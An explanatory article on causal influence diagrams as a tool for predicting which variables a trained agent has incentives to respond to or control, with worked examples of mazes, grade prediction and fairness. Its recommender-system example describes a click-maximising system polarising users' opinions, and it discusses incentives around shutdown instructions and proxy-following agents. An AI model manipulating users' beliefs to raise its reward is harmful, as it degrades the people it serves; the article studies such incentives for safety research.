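# Predicting which causal routes a trained agent relies on with causal influence diagrams

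## Trained policies, causal models and influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem that shows what an agent can observe, what its choices affect, and which outcomes earn it reward. AI safety researchers use these diagrams to work out which parts of the environment a machine learning system could benefit from responding to or influencing, given its training objective. The diagrams describe what the best policies for a task would do, but quite different policies can be equally good at the same task. Researchers then have to find out which of them training has produced.

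Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, studied two agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of one arm and a floor of either grass or sand. Agent A had trained on only two of the four possible mazes, where the floor type always predicted which arm held the pill, while agent B had trained on all four. In the two mazes from A's training, both agents reached the pill with an estimated probability of at least 0.987. Someone who watched only these runs could not tell whether an agent was following the pill or the floor.

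Both agents were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more. Its policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on many numbers called weights. The aim is a policy that maximises expected total reward, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats as an instance of the principle of maximising expected utility. One simple training algorithm, REINFORCE, runs the current policy for an episode and adds up the reward that followed each action, called the return. It then adjusts the weights so that actions with a high return become more probable in the situations where the policy took them, and actions with a negative return become less probable. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement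 and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the result as favouring actions "correlated with high return". The update does not depend on why an action led to reward. In A's two mazes, following the floor and following the pill produce exactly the same return, so reward alone does not favour either. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, so the trained policy is a fixed mapping from observations to actions.

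### Observing a value and setting it

A structural causal model makes the difference between the two agents precise. It contains endogenous variables, which are inside the model, and exogenous variables, which are unmodelled sources of randomness with a probability distribution over them. Each endogenous variable has a function that computes its value from its direct causes and its own source of randomness. The exogenous values and the functions together determine the values of all the endogenous variables. The causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose function takes it as an input, and it must not contain loops.

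In a causal model of A's training maze, a coin flip $C$ decides both the side the pill is on, $R$, and the type of floor, $F$. The arm that the agent ends up in, $T$, depends on $R$ and $F$ through the agent's policy. An intervention, written $do(R = r)$, replaces the function for $R$ with the constant $r$ and leaves every other function unchanged. The experimenter now chooses the pill's side, while the floor still depends on the coin flip. A soft intervention substitutes a different function instead of a constant, such as a second coin flip for the pill.

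Seeing the pill on the left is therefore not the same as putting it there. In A's training mazes, seeing it on the left also reveals the floor, whereas putting it there reveals nothing about the floor. Write $q_g$ for the probability that the agent goes left on grass when the pill is on the left, and $q_s$ for the same probability on sand. The chance of going left is an average of these two numbers in both cases, but with different weights:

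$$\text{pill seen on the left:}\quad q_g\,P(\text{grass} \mid R=l) + q_s\,P(\text{sand} \mid R=l)$$

$$\text{pill set on the left:}\quad q_g\,P(\text{grass}) + q_s\,P(\text{sand})$$

The first weights each floor by how often it accompanies a pill on the left, and the second by how often it occurs at all. A policy that follows the floor scores close to 1 on the first and close to one half on the second. Déletang and colleagues found this pattern in agent A. When they set the pill's side, A went to the pill with probability 0.536 when it was on the left and 0.473 when it was on the right, while agent B's probability of going to the pill stayed at 0.996. When they set the floor instead, A's choice almost always followed it and B's was close to even, which shows that A relies on the floor and B on the pill.

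The gap between observing an action and setting it can even reverse a ranking. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) describe a clinic with two treatments, where patients' ages are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and are uniformly distributed. Physicians give treatment 0 to everyone above 0.8 and treatment 1 to everyone else. Patients on treatment 0 recover if their age is below 0.4, and those on treatment 1 recover if it is below a lower threshold, say 0.3. In the clinic's records, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, because all of them are above 0.8, while 37.5% of those on treatment 1 do. If treatments were assigned regardless of age, 40% of patients would recover on treatment 0 and 30% on treatment 1, so a system that learned from the records alone would pick the worse treatment.

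Some questions about routes need one more construction. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, describe a recommender system whose posts $D$ affect a user's clicks $U$ in two ways: directly, because some posts are more clickable, and indirectly, because posts shift the user's opinions $O$, which in turn affect clicks. To isolate the indirect route, imagine that the user sees the posts the system actually chose but holds the opinions that some other posts $d$ would have produced. The resulting number of clicks is a nested counterfactual:

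$$U_{O_d}(\varepsilon) = U_o(\varepsilon), \quad \text{where } o = O_d(\varepsilon)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ stands for the values of all the exogenous variables. It is the same on both sides because the comparison concerns one user in one set of circumstances. The change to $d$ reaches the clicks only through opinion. This way of defining effects comes from the statistical theory of mediation. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2013) defined the effect transmitted along a restricted set of paths without holding the variables on the other paths fixed.

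### Causal influence diagrams

Influence diagrams were invented to help people make decisions. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the invention to the mid-1970s, when a single diagram replaced awkward decision trees. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, instead used the diagrams to predict what a machine learning system would do, and required every arrow to represent a causal relationship.

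The diagram has three kinds of node. Chance variables describe the environment, decisions are what the agent chooses, and utilities are what it is rewarded for. In the 2019 paper's example, a system recommends a daily calorie intake to a user who wears a fitness tracker. The recommendation is the decision and the user's fitness is the utility. Physical activity and the tracker's step count are chance variables. Activity affects both the step count and fitness, and the recommendation also affects fitness. An arrow into a decision, usually drawn dotted or dashed, is an information link, which means that the agent knows the variable's value when it chooses. The step count has such a link and physical activity does not, so the system can learn about activity only from the step count.

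A graph of this kind records which variables may affect which, but not the strength or sign of the effects. A model adds the functions and probabilities for everything except the decision, which has no function until somebody chooses a policy. A policy $\pi$ is a function that takes the observed variables, plus a source of randomness if the agent randomises, and returns a decision. Adding $\pi$ turns the model into an ordinary structural causal model, in which interventions, counterfactuals and expected utility have their usual meanings. An optimal policy maximises the expected sum of the utilities.

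In the maze's diagram, both the pill's side and the floor have information links to the decision. One policy copies the floor and another copies the pill, and each turns the same diagram into a different causal model. Both policies are optimal under A's training conditions. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) claim only that analysing incentives allows an imperfect prediction of behaviour, on the assumption that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. Such a prediction is attractive because it requires no knowledge of how the agent works inside. But when several policies are equally good, the assumption does not determine which one the agent has.

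Most of the theory concerns diagrams with a single decision, whereas an agent in a maze takes many steps. The usual remedy is to treat the whole policy as one decision, made at the start, that fixes the rule for every later step. Everitt and colleagues consider the single-decision setting adequate for supervised learning, for one-off choices that depend on a context, and for choosing a policy in a Markov decision process, the standard model of a task in which each action affects the state the agent faces next. In a later post on the Alignment Forum, Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out that treating the policy as one decision makes it impossible to say which individual decision an incentive belongs to, and that it works only when there is a single agent. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, instead keep the steps separate. Their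 model repeats over time and can include how an agent forms its memories as part of the problem.

### Which variables carry information about which

An observation can help an agent only if it carries information about an outcome that affects the reward. D-separation tests whether the graph allows this. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked given the values already known, where a path can follow arrows in either direction. Whether a path is blocked depends on how neighbouring variables along it are arranged, and there are three possible arrangements.

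In a chain, one variable affects a second, which affects a third. In the fitness example, the tracker could also compute a rough estimate of walking distance from the step count alone. Activity affects steps and steps affect the estimate, so the estimate is informative about activity. Once the step count is known, the estimate adds no information about activity, because knowing the middle variable of a chain blocks the path.

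A fork has a common cause in the middle. For example, physical activity raises both the step count and fitness, so the step count helps predict fitness although neither causes the other. Knowing the activity level would block this path, and the step count would then add no information about fitness.

A collider has a common effect in the middle, and the path through it is closed unless we know about that effect or one of its consequences. For example, a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm. The two are unrelated, so if we don't know whether the alarm rang, learning of an earthquake doesn't change the probability of a burglary. Once we know the alarm rang, learning of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely. Knowing that the security company called about the alarm also opens the path.

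A set of known variables blocks a path if it contains the middle of some chain or fork on that path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither the collider nor any of its descendants. Two variables are d-separated when the set blocks every path between them. In the fitness tracker example, every path from the distance estimate to fitness has the step count or the recommendation as the middle of a chain or fork. If both are known, the estimate is d-separated from fitness, and a system that has the step count gains nothing by also using the estimate.

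*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) explains why finding that two variables are d-separated tells us more than finding that they are not. If they are d-separated, they are independent given the known values in every model with that graph, whatever the functions and probabilities, so the lack of an open path is firm evidence that no information flows between them. If they are not d-separated, they are dependent in at least one such model. An open path therefore shows only that information might flow, since the functions in a particular model can ignore an input or cancel out its effect.

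### Interventions before and after training

Hammond and colleagues distinguish interventions made before a policy is chosen from those made after. In machine learning, the policy is chosen through training, so changing a variable in an agent's environment can have quite different results depending on whether the change comes before or after training. A change made before training affects what the system learns, but a trained policy cannot adapt to a later change by learning.

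Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, illustrate this with a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but the floor is icy and with probability 0.25 it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that has learned to go right gets the cheese in 70% of trials (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If the probability that the cheese is on the right is instead 0.1 throughout the trials from which the mouse learns, it will learn to go left and again get the cheese in 70% of trials. If the probability changes to 0.1 in a single trial after learning has settled, the mouse still goes right and its chance of getting the cheese drops to 30%. Most policies likewise would change only if somebody retrained them, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but, in general,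 not the policy it produces.

A fixed policy can still react to an intervention. Its mapping from observations to actions stays the same, but if the intervention changes the observations, the action may change too. For example, Agent B turned left when the experimenters moved the pill to the left, without learning anything new. Response incentives, which concern the variables that every optimal policy would react to, are defined in terms of interventions like this one, made after the policy is fixed.

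*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) idealises the agent further. It represents any shift in the data as an intervention, and defines a robustly capable agent as one that has an optimal policy for every such shift. In its example, a system answers questions about the weather from a station's reports, and after training the wind gauge jams at "no wind". A fixed policy that had learned to repeat the reports would keep answering "no wind". The idealised agent estimates the wind from the other measurements, much as if it had known of the fault before choosing a policy. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the distinction to intermediate cases, where agents know of some interventions but not others.

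The maze experiment contains both kinds of change. Moving the pill after agent A's training exposed a dependence on the floor that A had no chance to unlearn. Agent B's training amounts to making the same change earlier. With all four mazes equally common, a policy that follows the floor finds the pill only half the time, so it now earns less than a policy that follows the pill, though the two had previously earned the same reward.

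## What an optimal policy has reason to respond to

An agent may have no use for some variables it observes and still make decisions that depend on others it never observes. Researchers use three related concepts to work out which variables matter to an optimal policy: materiality, value of information and the response incentive. A variable can have one of these properties and lack another.

### Using information and responding to changes

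Suppose an agent earns 1 for calling a coin flip correctly and 0 for calling it wrongly. If it sees the coin first, it can always earn 1. If it doesn't, no policy earns more than 0.5 on average. The coin is therefore a material observation, which means that the agent cannot do as well without it. Write $\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M})$ for the highest expected utility that any policy achieves in a model $\mathcal{M}$, and $\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}$ for the same model without the information link from $X$ to the decision $D$. Everitt and colleagues define an observation $X$ as material if

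$$\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}) < \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M})$$

Every optimal policy uses every material observation. If an optimal policy ignored one, the agent could follow the same policy after we deleted the link and lose nothing, so the observation would not be material.

Value of information is the size of the loss, which is 0.5 for the coin. For a variable that the agent does not observe, we add an information link and calculate how much the highest achievable expected utility rises. In the fitness tracker example, physical activity could have positive value of information even though the system sees only the step count. This works only for variables that the decision does not affect, because otherwise the new link would create a loop in the graph.

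Materiality and value of information both compare the best policy for one environment with the best policy for another. In their Alignment Forum post, Everitt and colleagues point out that the comparison makes sense only if the decision-maker adapts to each environment. For a machine learning system, that corresponds to a change made before training. A response incentive concerns changes made after the policy is fixed. A policy $\pi$ responds to a chance variable $X$ if, in some circumstances $\varepsilon$, setting $X$ to some value $x$ changes the decision:

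$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$$

Both sides of the comparison use the same circumstances, including the policy's own source of randomness, so a decision that varies only because the policy randomises does not count as a response. $X$ has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it.

A variable can have value of information even when the agent cannot respond to it. Carey and colleagues, in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give the example of a pilot whose altitude sensors are broken beyond repair. The pilot would fly better knowing the altitude but cannot respond to it, so value of information overstates what shapes the pilot's decisions. A variable can also affect a decision indirectly, through something else. The Alignment Forum post describes a Mr Jones, who decides whether to water his lawn after reading the weather forecast and noticing whether the newspaper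 has arrived. He never observes the weather itself, but a change in the weather changes the forecast and so can change his decision. The newspaper's arrival has no bearing on the lawn, even though he observes it.

An agent can also use an observation without responding to it. Suppose an agent must report a secret bit, and it observes an encryption key and the encrypted bit. The encrypted bit equals the secret if the key is 0 and its opposite if the key is 1. Without the key the agent can only guess, so the key is material. But if somebody changes the key before encryption, the encrypted bit changes too, and the two changes cancel out when the agent decodes it. Every optimal policy reports the secret bit whatever the key is, so the key has no response incentive.

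### The graphical test

These definitions refer to a model, with all its functions and probabilities. Often we know only the graph. A graph admits an incentive if at least one model with that graph has it, and for diagrams with one decision there is a test for this:

1. Find the utilities that the decision can affect, $\mathbf{U}^D$. The agent's choice makes no difference to the others.
2. For each observation $X$, check whether it is d-separated from those utilities given the decision and all the other observations. With $\mathbf{Pa}^D$ for the set of observations, the condition is $X \perp \mathbf{U}^D \mid (\mathbf{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}$. If it holds, the observation and its information link are nonrequisite. Otherwise they are requisite.
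3. Delete every nonrequisite information link. The graph that remains is the minimal reduction.
4. To test a variable for a response incentive, look for a directed path from it to the decision in the minimal reduction.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a graph with one decision admits a response incentive on a chance variable if and only if the fourth step finds a path. They also proved that such a graph admits positive value of information for a variable if and only if the variable is a requisite observation once we add a link from that variable to the decision.

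The second step follows arrows in both directions, because an effect is evidence about its causes, but the fourth follows them only forwards, because influence passes only from cause to effect. The test for response incentives therefore needs a graph whose arrows are causal, while the test for value of information does not. If we reversed the arrow from the weather to the forecast, the diagram could still fit the same statistics, and it would still give the right answer about what Mr Jones would gain by knowing the weather. But no directed path would lead from the weather to the sprinkler, so we would wrongly conclude that he has no reason to respond to the weather.

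### An example: predicting grades

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a hypothetical university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The predicted grade is the decision, and the utility is accuracy, which depends on the predicted and actual grades. The predictor observes each applicant's gender and high school. In this example, race affects which high school a student attends, the high school affects the student's education, and education affects the grade. Gender has no effect on any of these.

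Gender is nonrequisite because knowing the predicted grade and the high school blocks every path from gender to accuracy. Gender's only arrow leads to the predicted grade, and knowing the predicted grade blocks the path that continues directly to accuracy. It also opens a path from gender back to the high school and on through education and grade to accuracy, because the predicted grade is a common effect of gender and high school. But the high school is also known, which blocks this second path. The high school is requisite because a path leads from it through education and grade to accuracy, and nothing on that path is known. The minimal reduction therefore keeps the high school's link to the predicted grade and removes gender's. It still contains a directed path from race to high school to predicted grade, so the graph admits a response incentive on race but not on gender.

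Race nevertheless has no value of information here. The system already knows the applicant's high school, which blocks every path from race to the actual grade, even if we add a link from race to the predicted grade. Suppose, for example, that there are two racial groups of equal size and two schools. The stronger school takes 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. In both groups, 90% of students at the stronger school get high grades, against 30% at the other. The system predicts a high or a low grade and earns 1 when it is right. Its best policy is to predict high grades for the stronger school and low grades for the other, which is right 80% of the time. Learning an applicant's race would not improve that accuracy. Every optimal policy still responds to race, because some applicants would have gone to a different school if their race had been different, and their predicted grades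 would have changed.

Now suppose the designers hide the high school from the predictor. Its best policy is then to predict a high grade for everyone, which is right 60% of the time. Knowing race would raise this to 68%, because 78% of the first group get high grades and only 42% of the second do. Race now has a value of information of 0.08. But a directed path no longer leads from race to the prediction, so race has no response incentive.

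The example bears on a definition of fairness by Kusner and colleagues. A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute $A$, such as race, if changing the attribute from $a$ to $a'$ would not change the probability of any decision, given what the agent observed and the person's actual attribute:

$$\Pr_\pi(D_{a'} = d \mid \mathbf{pa}^D, a) = \Pr_\pi(D = d \mid \mathbf{pa}^D, a)$$

Everitt and colleagues proved that all optimal policies violate this condition if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. A violation is possible whenever a directed path leads from the attribute to the decision, so a predictor with access to gender could treat men and women differently. But it never needs to do so to achieve the best accuracy, whereas a predictor that sees the high school may need to treat people unequally by race. Hiding the high school removes that need but lowers accuracy.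 The positive value of information is then a reason for caution, because a new input that race affects, such as a home address, could bring the unfairness back.

A response incentive does not distinguish between the routes by which an attribute affects a decision, and some routes may be acceptable. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, cites the admissions figures at Berkeley, where women were rejected more often than men because they tended to apply to departments with lower admission rates. Silvia Chiappa has argued that this effect of gender on admissions was not unfair on the college's part. Designers sometimes want a response incentive, for example on an instruction to shut down. If no directed path leads from the instruction to the decision in the minimal reduction, some optimal policy ignores the instruction.

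### What the test guarantees

The test is sound, which means that if it rules out an incentive, no model with that graph has the incentive. The proof for response incentives shows that some optimal policy ignores every nonrequisite link. It starts with any optimal policy and, for each combination of requisite observations, chooses one combination of nonrequisite observations that can occur alongside it. It then constructs a second policy that always does what the first would have done on seeing the actual requisite observations and the chosen nonrequisite values.

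The second policy has the same expected utility as the first. Each nonrequisite observation is d-separated from the relevant utilities given the decision and the other observations. The properties of d-separation then imply that all the nonrequisite observations together are d-separated from those utilities given the decision and the requisite observations. The expected utility of each decision therefore depends only on the requisite observations, so the decision that was best for the nonrequisite values we picked is also best for the actual ones. If the minimal reduction contains no directed path from $X$ to the decision, changing $X$ cannot change what the second policy does. At least one optimal policy then does not respond to $X$, so there is no response incentive on $X$.

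The maze from the previous section shows why the word "some" matters. The floor's link is nonrequisite because the floor adds nothing about the reward once the agent knows where the pill is. Following the floor was still optimal in the two mazes where agent A trained. If we apply the construction to that policy, pairing each position of the pill with the floor that always accompanied it, we get a policy that follows the pill. The theorem guarantees that this second policy exists and is optimal, but the floor-following policy is also optimal, and agent A had learned something close to that one.

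The test is also complete. If it does not rule out an incentive, at least one model with that graph has that incentive, so no test that uses only the graph could rule out more. Completeness doesn't follow from d-separation alone, because an observation can help predict the reward without changing which decision is best. For instance, rain may spoil a picnic wherever we hold it. Everitt and colleagues therefore construct a model in which the observation is worth having. In the simplest case, the model resembles the coin-calling game, where a coin flip determines both the observation and a hidden target that the decision must match. If the path from the observation to the utility contains colliders, the construction works like the encryption example, with the observation as the key.

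Despite completeness, a given system can lack an incentive that its graph admits. The maze's graph admits a response incentive on the pill's side, but the pill's side has no such incentive in agent A's two training mazes, because a policy that follows the floor is optimal and does not react when somebody moves only the pill. Neither the floor nor the pill is a material observation there, since each can replace the other. The coin flip that determines both does have a response incentive, because every optimal policy must go left on one outcome and right on the other. In agent B's four mazes, the floor and pill vary independently and every optimal policy follows the pill, so the pill's side has a response incentive.

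As with d-separation, a negative result therefore rules out an incentive if the graph is right, while a positive result shows only that one is possible. The test also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. Carey notes that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the graph allows one. He suggests that a proof might resemble the existing result that variables are dependent in almost all models when they are not d-separated.

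### Several decisions

We can apply these theorems to an agent's whole policy as one decision, or to one decision at a time with the rules for the others held fixed. The second approach suits response incentives, which already concern policies that cannot adapt. It suits value of information less well, because new information for one decision may change what the agent should do at the others.

van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, deal with several decisions at once. A diagram is soluble if we can put the decisions in an order such that the agent can choose the best rule for each one without knowing which rules it followed at the earlier ones. An agent that remembers all its past decisions and observations always meets this condition. An agent that forgets things can meet it too, provided that what it forgets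 is no longer useful.

In a soluble diagram, the test deletes nonrequisite links one at a time, because deleting one link can make another nonrequisite. The order of deletion does not affect the final graph. Nilsson and Lauritzen showed in 2000 that a link deleted in this way has no value in any model. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved that if a link from a chance variable remains, observing that variable has positive value of information in some model with that graph.

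The proof needed a new construction because a later decision can make an earlier one's information unnecessary. Suppose an agent observes a coin flip before each of two decisions. Before the second, it also observes a signal that depends on the first, and it earns 1 if its second decision matches the coin. It doesn't need the coin for the first decision, because it can copy the coin at the second. To make the coin useful for the first decision, van Merwijk and colleagues add another task. At the first decision, the agent selects one of two hidden random bits. At the second, it sees which bit was selected and that bit's value, then names one of the bits and states its value. It earns 1 if the stated value is correct, and another 1 if the named bit is the one the coin picks out. An agent that sees the coin at the first decision can select the right bit and earn 2. Without seeing it then, the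 agent selects the wrong bit half the time and must either guess the right bit's value or name the wrong bit, so it earns at most 1.75 on average.

The result does not cover links through which an agent remembers its own past decisions. Suppose two decisions jointly determine the reward, and the agent observes the first when making the second. The test classifies that link as requisite, but if there is nothing else to observe, the agent can choose the best pair of decisions in advance and does not need to remember the first.

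Remembering a decision can be valuable when that decision carries information. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives an example with two decisions. The first observes a coin, the second observes only the first decision, and the agent earns 1 if the second matches the coin. Because the first decision can encode the coin's value, the agent can earn 1 with the link between the decisions, but only 0.5 on average without it. This diagram is not soluble, because the best rule for the second decision depends on how the first encodes the coin.

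In 2020, Lee and Bareinboim published a test that can rule out materiality in some insoluble diagrams, but nobody has proved it complete. It rules out an observation's materiality only if several conditions hold. The first is that the outcome is d-separated from the choice of rule for the decisions in question, given those decisions and their remaining observations. Carey and colleagues studied graphs where every decision can affect the outcome and every observation is informative about the outcome, given the decision it informs and that decision's other observations. They proved that if the first condition fails for every observation in such a graph, each observation is material in some model.

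Whether the remaining conditions are necessary is an open question. It is hard to settle because an agent can pass information along in unexpected ways. In one graph that Carey and colleagues studied, the agent can encode an observation's value in two other decisions and recover it later by comparing them, so it no longer needs the link that was supposed to be valuable. Carey and colleagues can hide the information in some graphs by adding noise or limiting how much a decision can convey, but they have no general method.

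Less is settled about response incentives when there are several decisions. Carey shows that the single-decision test can still rule them out if we apply it to one decision and treat all the others as chance variables. If the test finds no directed path, there is no response incentive at that decision, whatever rules the agent follows at the others. If it finds a path, some set of rules for the other decisions makes a response incentive possible, but they may be rules that no optimal policy would use. Carey does not prove a complete test for when the other decisions are also optimal, and van Merwijk and colleagues leave extending their methods to response incentives for future work.

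## What an optimal policy has reason to influence

An agent's decision also changes the world, and some of those changes affect its reward. Everitt and colleagues use two concepts to identify the variables involved. A variable has positive value of control if the agent would gain from being able to set it. It has an instrumental control incentive if the decision the agent actually faces affects its expected reward through that variable.

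### Value of control

Mr Jones, who reads the forecast and then decides whether to water his lawn, would do better still if he could choose the weather. To define value of control, we let the agent choose a policy $\pi$ and also a new function $g^X$ for the variable $X$. This is a soft intervention, so the new function can use the same inputs as the old one. Write $\mathcal{U}$ for the sum of the utilities and $\mathcal{U}_{g^X}$ for that sum once the new function is in place. The value of control is the amount that the agent gains by choosing both the function and the policy instead of the policy alone, and it is positive when

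$$\max_{g^X,\, \pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}_{g^X}] \;-\; \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}] \;>\; 0$$

Controlling $X$ can also make it more informative, because the new function can depend on the causes of $X$. For example, Mr Jones might want to control the forecast to make it more accurate, as Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out in *Incentives from a Causal Perspective*, the Alignment Forum post that introduced him.

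The minimal reduction is the graph without its nonrequisite information links. In a graph with one decision, any other variable can have positive value of control if and only if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from that variable to a utility. The weather has such a path because it affects the grass directly, and the forecast has one because it affects the grass through the sprinkler. The newspaper has none, since its only path to the grass began with the link that the reduction deleted.

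Many variables pass this test even though the agent cannot influence them. In an example from Carey and colleagues, a chess program would always gain if its opponent resigned at once, even when the program cannot make that happen. Value of control therefore picks out more variables than those that shape a policy, as value of information did for the pilot with broken altitude sensors.

### The instrumental control incentive

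To restrict attention to what the decision can reach, Everitt and colleagues use a nested counterfactual like the one for opinions and clicks. Suppose the agent follows an optimal policy $\pi^*$, but $X$ takes the value that some other decision $d$ would have given it. Everything that does not depend on $X$ still follows the actual decision. Write $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ for the resulting utility. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy, the agent can find itself with some observations $\mathbf{pa}^D$ for which at least one alternative decision $d$ gives

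$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,\mathcal{U} - \mathcal{U}_{X_d} \,\big|\, \mathbf{pa}^D\,\big] \neq 0$$

The Alignment Forum post explains this by splitting the agent's decision into two copies. One copy affects the world only through $X$, and the other affects it in every other way. If the first copy affects expected utility, the incentive exists for $X$. In mediation theory, this is a non-zero average indirect effect of the decision on utility through $X$.

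The graphical test is simpler than the others. A graph with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to a utility that passes through $X$ or ends there:

$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U$$

We don't need the minimal reduction, because the graph has no loops and a path that leaves the decision cannot come back to it through an information link.

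If no directed path leads from the decision to $X$, changing the decision would not change $X$. If none leads from $X$ to a utility, changing $X$ would not change any utility. In both cases the expected difference in utility is zero, so no model with that graph has the incentive. To prove completeness, Carey and colleagues take any graph with a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility. They construct a model in which each variable after the decision on that path copies the one before it, and all variables off the path stay at 0. The agent gets a utility of 1 by choosing 1, but would get 0 if $X$ instead took the value it would have had after a choice of 0.

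*Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues) compares value of control with instrumental control incentives in a one-step task. The agent sees an initial state and acts. The initial state and the action determine the next state, which determines the reward. The initial state has value of control because a better starting point would help, but it has no instrumental control incentive because the action comes too late to change it. The next state and the reward have both.

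*MONA* (2025) applies the test to a training method that scores each action by its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, ignoring the rewards of later steps. In a longer task, the test finds a path through every later state and reward under ordinary reinforcement learning, but only through the next state and that step's two scores under the new method. *MONA* presents both findings as facts about the agent's incentives. Since a path shows only that the graph admits an incentive, the firmer finding is that the new method creates no incentive to influence states further ahead.

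### A worked example: posts and opinions

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned that a system trained to maximise clicks may change its users so that their clicks become easier to predict. The recommender system from the discussion of nested counterfactuals models this worry. The user's opinion lies on a directed path from the choice of post to clicks, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on that opinion.

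To see whether a particular system has that incentive, we need numbers, and the ones that follow are invented. The system shows each user either a mild post or a polarising one and earns 1 for a click. A user's opinion turns extreme with probability 0.1 after a mild post and 0.6 after a polarising one. Moderate users click on mild posts with probability 0.4 and on polarising posts with probability 0.3. Extreme users click with probability 0.6 and 0.8 respectively. The expected number of clicks for each post is then

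$$\text{mild:}\quad 0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.42$$

$$\text{polarising:}\quad 0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.60$$

The only optimal policy is to show the polarising post. Now suppose that the user sees the polarising post but holds the opinion that a mild post would have produced. Expected clicks fall to 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35. This differs from 0.60, so the opinion does have an instrumental control incentive here. The same calculation works for the mild post, which gives four combinations:

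| | Opinion as after a mild post | Opinion as after a polarising post |
|---|---|---|
| **Mild post** | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| **Polarising post** | 0.35 | 0.60 |

The opinion also has value of control. A system that could set users' opinions directly would make every user extreme and show polarising posts, which would raise expected clicks by 0.20, to 0.80.

In the left-hand column, the mild post is the better choice. The diagram and the numbers together therefore give a testable prediction. If the designers ensure that no post shifts opinions more than a mild one does, and then train the system again, the best policy is to show mild posts. If the system still learned to show polarising posts, that would be evidence that training had not found the best policy, or that the model was wrong, perhaps because it left out another route from posts to clicks. The prediction applies only to a change made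 before training, because a finished policy that always shows polarising posts would keep showing them.

A system can have an instrumental control incentive even when blocking the route would not change its best choice. Suppose moderate users clicked on polarising posts with probability 0.5 instead of 0.3. The polarising post would then earn 0.68, or 0.53 if users' opinions were what they would be after a mild post. These two figures differ, so the incentive is still there. But 0.53 is more than the 0.42 from a mild post, so showing the polarising post would be best even if it could not shift anybody's opinion.

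### Why the arrows have to be causal

The prediction would fail if opinions did not affect clicks. Suppose that excitable users are more likely to turn extreme after a polarising post and also more likely to click on it, whatever their opinions. The system's records could show the same click rates for moderate and extreme users as before. But if posts could not shift opinions, the excitable users would still click, and the polarising post would still earn 0.60.

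In an appendix, Everitt and colleagues reduce the problem to two small models. In both, the agent chooses $D$ to be 0 or 1, and $X$ copies the decision. The models differ only in how the utility comes about:

$$\text{first model:}\quad X = D, \quad U = X + D$$

$$\text{second model:}\quad X = D, \quad U = 2D$$

Only the first diagram has an arrow from $X$ to $U$. Since $X$ always equals $D$, the utility in both models is 0 when the agent chooses 0 and 2 when it chooses 1, under every policy. The best decision is therefore 1 in both, and observation alone cannot distinguish them. Suppose the agent chooses 1 but $X$ takes the value it would have had after a choice of 0. The utility drops to 0 + 1 = 1 in the first model, so $X$ has an instrumental control incentive there, but it stays at 2 in the second, where $X$ has none.

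Both diagrams satisfy an older, weaker notion of causality, from Heckerman and Shachter in the 1990s, because in each one every variable that responds to the decision is downstream of it. If $X$ really affects the utility, only the first diagram gives the right incentives. According to the appendix, $X$ also has positive value of control. The first graph allows this, but if $X$ can only be 0 or 1, it isn't true in this model, because the agent already sets $X$ to its best value. An agent can therefore have an instrumental control incentive on a variable even when it would gain nothing from more control over it.

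A second pair of models in the appendix differs in the direction of an arrow. In the first, $Y$ is a coin flip with value 0 or 1, $X$ copies $Y$, and the utility is $X + D$. The agent gets 1.5 on average by choosing $D = 1$, and would get 2 if it could also set $Y$ to 1, so $Y$ has value of control. If $X$ is instead the coin flip and $Y$ the copy, the records look the same, but setting $Y$ has no effect on the utility.

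### How far the graph can take us

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not help to compare the strength of different incentives. In the recommender example, suppose a polarising post turned users extreme with probability 0.11 instead of 0.6. The mild post would then be the better choice, with 0.42 expected clicks against 0.355. If the user were given the opinion that a polarising post would have produced, the mild post's expected clicks would rise from 0.42 to 0.422. This difference of 0.002 meets the definition of an instrumental control incentive, as did the earlier difference of 0.25, and the graph is the same in both cases. How to quantify an agent's degree of influence remains an open question.

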